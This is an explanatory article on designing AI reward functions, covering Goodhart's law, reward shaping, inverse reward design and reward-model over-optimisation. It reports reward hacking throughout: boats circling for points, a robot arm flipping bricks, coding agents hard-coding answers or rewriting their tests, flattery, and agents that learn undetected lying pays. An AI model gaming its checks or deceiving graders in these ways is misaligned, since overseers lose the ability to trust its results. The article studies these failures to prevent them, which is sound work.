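# Specifying an AI system's objective: designing the reward and excluding illegitimate gains

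## What an objective is and the two ways of setting one

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to increase. For a chess program it may be the chance of winning, and for a language model that writes software it may be the share of automated tests that its code passes. Designers must express the objective in a form that a computer can evaluate, usually a single number, which seldom captures everything they want. This problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend.

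The worry is older than machine learning. Van Roy (2025) begins the lecture notes *Reward Learning* with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. Van Roy then quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

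### Reward, policy and return

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, assigns the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, which today is usually a neural network. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

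Actions have delayed consequences, so training aims to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over time. Many algorithms also discount, multiplying each reward by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Repeated small rewards can therefore outweigh a single immediate reward of 9, which matters a good deal when the small rewards come from something nobody wanted.

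In chess the reward can match the goal exactly, because a player cares about keeping the queen only as a means of winning. Van Roy assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other. Few tasks are like this, because most have too many possible situations to value one by one, and people would need more time and thought than they can spare to convey what they want in each.

### The gap between the reward and the goal

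The intended goal is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward they actually use, an imperfect stand-in for that goal. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case of a mismatch between the two in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and nothing directly for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race. Training instead produced a policy that steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and turned it in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human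 players. Circling earned a higher return than racing because the boat could hit the same three targets on every lap, whereas a racing boat leaves its targets behind.

A small mistake in a reward can teach a robot the wrong behaviour. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, since random movements almost never produce one, so they added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping. In one version they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. As Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning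 the brick upside down, without lifting or stacking it. In another version the arm did not stack the bricks because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward.

Popov and colleagues did get a reward that worked, and their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Krakovna and colleagues explain what the flawed reward left out. Besides a high bottom face, a proper description would require that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. A designer can easily miss one such condition, and a person asked to stack two bricks would never need to be told any of them.

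Both cases are examples of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. Neither involved a fault in the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to test an algorithm can count finding a loophole as a success. They also argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a previously harmless error may become harmful as algorithms improve.

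A surprising solution can be legitimate. The Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, but the move was welcome because it helped to win the game, which was the goal. An illegitimate gain, such as the flipped brick, is an increase in reward obtained in a way the designers would not accept if they saw it. The category therefore depends on human judgement, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell illegitimate solutions from legitimate novel ones.

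*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave machine-learning researchers an early statement of the problem. It lists five research problems and traces two of them, reward hacking and negative side effects, to a wrong objective. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can disable its vision, and if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. Side effects arise when the reward leaves out something that matters. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward.

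Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have general causes and don't each come down to one careless designer. For example, an agent often perceives only part of what it is supposed to achieve, and the device that computes its reward is part of its environment, so the agent may be able to tamper with it. They had few real cases, and they acknowledged that in the simple systems of 2016 such problems might not occur, or that developers could correct them along the way. The evidence has since grown. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on language models, covering behavior from padded answers and flattery of the user to coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them.

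### Goodhart's law

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, attributes the best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. In an ordinary office, the robot uses more bleach the more it cleans, so bleach consumption looks like a fair measure of cleaning. But a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

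Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus random error, so whoever picks the highest scorers picks partly for luck. No inexact measure escapes this, but it is mild, since in the simple case high scorers are still better than average.
- Extremal: selection pushes into unusual territory where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
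- Causal: someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with different aims responds to the measure. The stock example, possibly legendary, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

How much damage any of these does depends on how strongly the measure is optimised. In AI training, this strength is called optimisation pressure, meaning how far training or search moves the policy towards higher reward. A proxy may work well for describing behaviour and for mild selection, and fail only under strong optimisation, so Goodhart's law does not rule out all use of proxies.

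### Direct specification and exclusion

A designer can set an objective in two ways, each addressing one of two technical obstacles described in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The first obstacle is specifying the right objective, and the second is designing systems that avoid bad behaviour even when the objective does not quite match the designer's intentions. Direct specification addresses the first by making the reward match the intended goal, whether the designer writes the reward by hand or has it learned from data such as people's judgements. Exclusion addresses the second. It accepts an imperfect reward but stops some ways of raising it from counting.

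To specify the boat's objective directly, a designer would reward its position in the race and its finishing time. To exclude illegitimate gains instead, the designer could keep the game's score but count each target only once.

If direct specification succeeded, there would be nothing to police, because every increase in reward would be an increase in what the designers want, and a stronger optimiser would do more good. But the reward would have to capture what they want very accurately. Excluding illegitimate gains requires a different kind of knowledge. A designer who could never write down everything that makes a program good may still recognise at once that deleting its tests is cheating. However, the designer has to foresee the routes to such gains, or describe them in general terms, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every kind of "vase" in a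 large environment. Critics also argue that banning one route invites a near-copy of it.

Specifying the reward directly and excluding a route both produce a reward function, but they require the designer to know different things. To specify the reward directly, she has to know how good outcomes are relative to one another. To exclude flipping the brick, for example by subtracting 10 points for it, she only has to recognise flipping and make sure that it is never worthwhile.

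Most real systems mix the two. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a designer who writes down "perform task X" usually means something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints", which joins a specified task to a set of exclusions. The standard recipe for training language models on human feedback, as Wang and colleagues give it, has the same double structure. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

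E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is a reward learned from people's preferences, so the first term is an attempt at direct specification. In the second term, π_ref is the base policy, the model before reward training, which serves as a reference for ordinary behaviour. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is a blunt form of exclusion because it discourages behaviour that was rare in the base policy without forbidding any specific route to reward. A developer who fully trusted r would have much less reason to include it.

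### A worked example: repairing a program

Suppose an agent must repair a faulty program, and a grader scores the agent by the share of tests the program passes. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct answer. The agent can repair part of the fault, repair all of it, hard-code the tested answers, or edit the tests so that they pass regardless of what the program does. For example, if the tests ask for the weekday of five dates, an agent that hard-codes the answers writes those five weekdays into the program, which then fails on nearly all other dates. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

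| Strategy | Frequency under the base policy | Test score (proxy reward) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial genuine repair | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Full genuine repair | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hard-coding the tested answers | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Editing the tests | 0.005 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

True value is what the designers would say the result is worth if they knew everything about it. Editing the tests has a negative true value because the fault remains and the owner can no longer use the tests to find it.

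Real AI systems cheat in both ways. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites language models that hard-coded solutions to pass tests, and Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests as a typical hack by coding agents.

The average true value of the base policy is each strategy's value weighted by its frequency:

0.68 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.015 × 0.20 + 0.005 × (−0.50) = 0.6785

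or about 0.68. The same sum with test scores in place of true values gives 0.698. Anyone who checked the tests against the base policy's ordinary work would find that they overstate its quality by about 0.02 and would probably be satisfied with them. A pure score maximiser, by contrast, always chooses the strategy with the highest test score. It edits the tests every time, scores a perfect 1.00, and is worth −0.50.

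Between these two points, the table illustrates Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection as a threshold that keeps only cases with a high enough measured score. If we draw many attempts from the base policy and keep those that score at least 0.80, the partial repairs drop out and the average true value rises to about 0.85, so selecting on the test score helps. Raising the threshold to 0.95 also removes the full repairs. This leaves three hard-coded programs for every set of edited tests, with an average true value of 0.025. At a threshold of 1.00, only edited tests remain.

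Direct specification would change the scores so that the full repair scored highest. Exclusion would keep the scores and remove strategies from the table. If the designers exclude only the editing of tests, the maximiser switches to hard-coding, which is worth 0.20. If they also exclude hard-coding, it carries out the full repair, worth 0.90. An overly broad rule could exclude some full repairs too. For example, a ban on touching any test file would exclude a proper repair that requires updating one. Partial repair could then be the best permitted strategy, and its value of 0.60 is less than the base policy achieved before training on the reward.

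## Writing the reward by hand

A designer who writes a reward by hand decides which events earn reward and how much each one counts, and usually adds hints that speed up learning. Before training, she can check how the formula ranks whole courses of behaviour. Afterwards, she revises it based on what the agent does. Driving is unusually well documented because *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for cars and reconstructed ten of them in detail, largely by writing to their authors.

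### Rewarding ends or steps on the way

The standard textbooks advise designers to reward the outcome they want and let the agent discover how to achieve it. Knox and colleagues explain why, using a car as an example. People want both safety and fuel economy, so giving up a little fuel economy for more safety is an overall improvement if the reward weights the two correctly. But nobody wants lane-centring for its own sake, so a car that gives up safety to stay closer to the middle of its lane has made things worse.

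A reward based only on the outcome comes late. At the end of an hour's drive, a learning algorithm can hardly work out which of thousands of decisions helped. The same problem arose with the Lego-stacking arm. Designers therefore reward intermediate steps, as at least 13 of the 19 driving publications did. Some rewarded the car for overtaking or penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

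A small reward for a useful step can ruin the result. Van Roy gives an example from a 2026 paper he wrote with Marklund and Infanger. An agent waits in a common state until it gets a chance to move on, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, collects a large prize and goes back to waiting. Say the prize is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step, which is the best any policy can do. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the prize, changes its reward to 1, a twentieth of the prize. An agent that stays there for good collects 1 per step, while one that keeps going for the prize collects 21 per cycle, or about 0.21 per step. Training on this reward favours staying, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

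Even a genuine outcome can be hard to quantify. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the fraction of its route it covers. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. They write that they would certainly prefer the cancellations for their own commutes.

### Setting the weights

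Most designers multiply each component of the reward by a weight and add the results. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 if the car moves wholly onto the pavement, 2 if wholly into the other lane, and 0.00002 if a collision wrecks it.

A sum like this is easy to write and read, but its terms come in different units, and facts about metres or km/h don't determine how many metres a collision is worth. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers so often set the weights by trial and error. They suggest expressing every term in money instead, which would make the weights unnecessary. Governments already put prices on small risks to life. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts the price of a one-in-a-million risk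 of death at $11.60. Knox and colleagues didn't build such a reward, and they knew of nobody who had trained a car on one.

Weighted sums don't suit every goal. If a trip counts as a success only when the car arrives and hits nothing, no amount of progress should make up for a crash, but in a weighted sum it can. Designers can also postpone choosing the weights by using multi-objective methods, which train a set of policies. They then choose a policy once they know, for example, the price of fuel. They still have to settle on weights eventually, but they can do so without training again.

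### Hints, and the bicycle that went in circles

Reward shaping means adding an extra amount to the reward to guide learning, and it can go badly wrong. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which an agent learned by trial and error to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. In an early attempt, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalized for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near its starting point, because it collected the bonus whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it turned back.

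Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. For the bicycle it could be the number of metres by which the agent has closed in on the goal. The hint for moving from state s to the next state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

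where γ is the discount factor. To see what these hints add up to over a journey through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discount each one and take the sum:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the journey never ends and the potentials are bounded, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the last term vanishes. If the journey ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term is the same for every policy that starts from s₀, so it cannot change which policy has the highest return.

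In this example, γ = 0.99 and the bicycle rides in a small loop from A to B to C and back to A. B is 10 metres nearer the goal than A, and C is 5 metres nearer than A. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 10 and 5.

| Leg | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus | Potential-based bonus after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.90 | 9.9000 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.99 × 5 − 10 = −5.05 | −4.9995 |
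| C to A | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 5 = −5.00 | −4.9005 |
| Whole lap | 10 | | 0 |

Suppose the goal is 100 metres away, in ten legs of 10 metres each, and reaching it gives a reward of 100. With the bonus for progress only, riding straight there has a discounted return of about 187, with 96 from bonuses and 91 from arriving. Circling for ever has a return of about 337, so the best policy is to circle. With the potential-based bonus, circling has a return of 0 and riding to the goal has a return of 91, the same as with no bonus. The potential-based bonus would also have fixed Van Roy's example, because an agent that stays in a state with positive potential receives γΦ − Φ at each step, which is slightly negative.

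Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form may make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the return that each action will bring. Wiewiora later showed, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that an algorithm starting with estimates based on the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses. The bonuses are in effect a first guess about which situations are promising, which the algorithm can revise with experience.

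The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly training will find it. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the ideal potential is the true long-run value of each state, since the algorithm then only has to look one step ahead, but a designer who knew those values would have little need for training. For a humanoid robot learning to walk, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses barely sped up learning compared with ordinary ones, though they tolerated rescaling better and so needed less careful tuning. A potential also cannot fix a bad reward, because it preserves whatever policy was best before, including one that exploits a loophole.

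But researchers have often ignored the method. Eight of the ten driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reconstructed contained shaping. None of the papers that used shaping separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe.

### Ranking whole trips

Adding up a reward over a complete trip can expose errors that are hard to spot in the formula. Few people can say how many points a trip deserves, but they can often tell at once which of two trips is better, and the better trip should have the higher total. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Under the CARLA reward, on a one-kilometre route, the parked car scores 0. The other car earns 500 for distance and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the crash, for a total of about 501. The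 comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

For the remaining two, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and let G stand for the total reward of a trip. Driving and parking score the same when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

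One of the two rewards was for crossing road junctions. Knox and colleagues estimated its totals at 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash, which gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

or about five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is only about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is 0.11 km per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashed every 110 metres would be as good as one that never moved. The other reward broke even at 1.02 km per collision. That was the strictest of the nine, and it would still approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, on the authors' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash.

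These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but no reasonable change in those assumptions would close a gap of 2,000. One of the seven rewards that failed the simpler comparison was for a racing game, where real-world safety is irrelevant.

A better defence of lenient rewards is that a beginner crashes so often that, under a realistic collision penalty, its best choice is to stay parked, so it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defines the task and shouldn't depend on the agent's skill. They would start from a policy that already drives passably, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its full value as the driving improves. This seems right in principle, but they left it to later work to show that either method trains a good driver.

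These two comparisons belong to a list of eight checks. Another check is for loopholes. The designer takes a trip in which the agent did something unwanted and compares its score with that of the same trip without the unwanted behaviour. In the racing game, the trained car stayed in the centre of the track when a better line was available, because it was rewarded for being there. The designer should also look for outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as passengers' comfort, and for outcomes that it counts twice. For example, separate penalties for collisions and repair costs penalise the same damage twice.

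This advice is hard to follow. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and judged it impractical to verify by hand that a reward encourages nothing undesirable in a domain as complex as traffic. Comparing crashing with parking works because anyone can think of those two trips. A reward that passes that test may still rank some third trip absurdly, and a strong optimiser may find that trip.

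### Revising by trial and error

Most designers train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and train again. All eight author teams who told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward had repeated this process until the driving satisfied them. The method catches blatant loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic ones in the driving papers. But it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of test roads. Designers then typically train for longer, and nobody knows how the agent will behave under that reward.

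Knox and colleagues accept that a designer may tune hints freely as long as she keeps them separate from the true reward. She may also change the true reward when she has learned something about what she wants by watching the agent, but not merely to make the training curve look better.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computer experiments that designers can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm and its settings. They then watched experts design rewards for a small simulated world, and the experts overfit their rewards too. The experts typically scored each situation by how good it was in itself. This ignores how small scores add up when the agent can collect them repeatedly, which is why the bicycle went round in circles.

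Language models can now do some of this work. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write rewards as program code, trained simulated robots on each candidate, and gave the model the results so that it could write better rewards. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. But people had to supply a separate measure of success for choosing between candidates. The method speeds up trial-and-error design, and it works where someone can already measure success but needs a reward that is easier to learn from. If the measure is wrong, searching faster for rewards that raise it doesn't help. Van Roy concluded in his notes of December 2025 that writing a safe reward by hand is too hard for complex environments, and he turned to learning the reward from people's choices.

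### Treating the written reward as evidence

Trial and error can at best produce a reward that works in the settings the designer tried. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from this limitation and proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreting it in light of the settings she had in mind when she wrote it.

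The paper gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only grass, dirt and targets. After deployment the robot encounters lava, to which her reward assigns no sensible value. An agent that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight into it. But on Alice's maps, a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

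To make this precise, the method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training setting, as measured by her true goal. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ stands for the weights she wrote, w* for the weights she has in mind, and M̃ for the training setting. The term φ(ξ) lists what happens on a route ξ, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and the average is taken over the routes an agent would take if it followed w̃. The number β represents how competent the designer is. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability for each possible w*, given the reward she wrote.

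An invented example shows how an agent could use the result. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the target and −1 for each step. A four-step route crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes eight steps. The training maps had no lava, so suppose the agent considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The detour's total reward is 2 in all three cases, while the short route's is −4, 6 or 16, with an average of 6. An agent that maximises the average reward therefore crosses the lava, even though it has correctly inferred that it doesn't know the lava's weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their agent judge each route by the worst plausible weights, so it compares −4 with 2 and takes the detour.

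They tested the idea on grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. When the agent had a separate indicator for each type of ground, it reliably avoided the lava. It also did well in a harder version with no lava indicator, where it saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. Every method did much worse when a classifier trained on the three familiar types (dirt, grass and target) first labelled the squares, because it sometimes labelled lava as target.

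A designer who uses this method doesn't have to foresee lava, only to record where she tested her reward. In that respect the method comes close to exclusion, since it keeps an imperfect reward and stops the agent from relying on it in unfamiliar places. The drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, is that their agent would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. They expected that it would have to ask the designer questions. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer compare candidate rewards. The original experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums, and no human designer took part. In the model, a designer's errors are random, whereas the experts whom Booth and colleagues watched repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

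### Whether one number can express the goal

The right reward can be hard to find, and for some goals it may not exist. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what is now called the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. As a simple example, suppose a robot passes through two corridors and can keep left or right in each. Its owner doesn't mind which side it chooses, as long as it chooses the same side in both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. Both consistent policies must earn more than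 both inconsistent ones, so L₁ + L₂ must be greater than L₁ + R₂, and R₁ + R₂ must be greater than R₁ + L₂. The first requirement means that L₂ is greater than R₂, and the second means that R₂ is greater than L₂, so no choice of the four rewards can satisfy both.

The designer can fix this by adding to the robot's state a record of which side it took in the first corridor. A reward for matching that side is then easy to write. This weakens the counterexample, but it still shows that a reward can fail, however carefully the designer sets the weights, because the state leaves out something the goal depends on.

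*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) sets out the conditions under which a reward can represent the designer's preferences. Those preferences must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility, plus a fifth that governs how preferences carry over from one moment to the next. One of the classical axioms, continuity, underlies the break-even calculation for cars. It requires that if success is better than parking and parking is better than a crash, then some mixture of successes and crashes is exactly as good as parking. Someone who would accept no risk of a fatal crash, however small, for any number of successful trips violates this axiom, and no ordinary reward represents that person's preferences. Another axiom requires that the designer can compare any two outcomes, which is hard to meet when the reward has to represent passengers, pedestrians and regulators together.

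A goal that satisfies every axiom still needs a grader that can compute the reward from what it observes. Steven Byrnes makes this point in *Reward Function Design*, a guide for researchers. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, as nearly every reward in the literature does. Such a reward can penalize an agent only for being caught lying, not for lying itself. He argues that an agent that sometimes lies undetected and benefits will learn that undetected lying is rewarded, and will apply that lesson to much larger matters as it grows more capable.

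Byrnes thinks the remedy may be a reward that depends partly on what happens inside the agent, and he takes human social instincts as evidence that this is possible. People feel pride just from imagining that a friend would approve, even when nobody is watching. He gives the example of a penalty triggered only by seeing a spider, which you can avoid by closing your eyes. That wouldn't work if believing a spider is nearby also triggered the penalty.

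Byrnes's argument is conceptual and mainly concerns a type of AI that nobody has yet built, though he extends it to language models that owe most of their ability to reinforcement learning. The premise that graders miss some misconduct is hard to dispute. How far an agent would generalise from small undetected offences to large ones is an empirical question, and the guide includes no experiment on it. The guide also doesn't provide a finished reward function. Byrnes says he doesn't have all the answers and presents his ideas as ways of thinking about the problem.

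## Learning the reward from judgements, or reading it off tests

Choosing the better of two car trips can help check a hand-written reward, but such choices can also supply the reward itself. Developers of language models collect thousands of human choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the policy's answers in place of people. When a computer can check a result directly, as with a sum or a program, developers often reward the policy for passing the check instead of using a reward model.

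### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, the score r, for an answer to a prompt. People supply choices and not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write it as

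P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B) / β))

Here β measures the noise in people's choices. The larger it is, the less a difference in score affects the choice. When β is 1, two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, an answer that leads by 0.8 has a 69 percent chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95 percent chance.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the answer the person chose. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the scores need a larger correction. In that second case, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is 0.69 in size. A step of 0.5 times the slope raises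 B's score by 0.345, to 0.745, and lowers A's by the same amount, to 0.855. The formula now gives B a probability of 0.47, and the loss falls to 0.75.

Real training adjusts the network's parameters, so the scores of similar answers move as well. A reward model can therefore grade answers that nobody has compared, but it may also learn to reward length itself if raters tended to choose longer answers.

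The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave each probability unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank two bad answers, but no fixed score marks an answer as acceptable.

A single score also hides disagreement. If 60 percent of raters prefer a short answer and 40 percent prefer a long one, the best fit scores the short answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that maximises the score then gives everyone the short answer. Wang and colleagues describe a reward model as a lossy compression of people's varied values, which lets the policy exploit easily learned features such as an authoritative tone. Replacing the human raters with an AI judge is cheaper, but the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots.

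### Over-optimisation

As training proceeds, the policy's answers drift away from those the raters compared, and the reward model's scores may no longer be accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can drift before this does harm. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

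They did this in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. In both cases they measured distance from the base policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed two simple curves:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

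R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and this β has nothing to do with the noise in the Bradley-Terry formula. At first the gold score rises at a rate set mostly by α, and then the β term overtakes it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
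|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | about 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | about 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | about 16 | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted results beyond that range, up to n = 60,000.

One prompt in the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, so a developer can't detect over-optimisation by inspecting a handful of answers.

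Larger proxy models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so distance is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods.

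Random error in the proxy can't explain the whole pattern. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy would be real and the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, where the proxy fails on answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but beyond some length quality stops improving while the proxy score keeps rising.

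*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that train the policy directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. It found the same kind of curve, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate it either.

The second concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad and colleagues propose that the peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the two fit almost equally well. Growth in proportion to the number of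 comparisons explained only 57.1 percent. Under the proposed law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. A model again supplied the judgements, and the study selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

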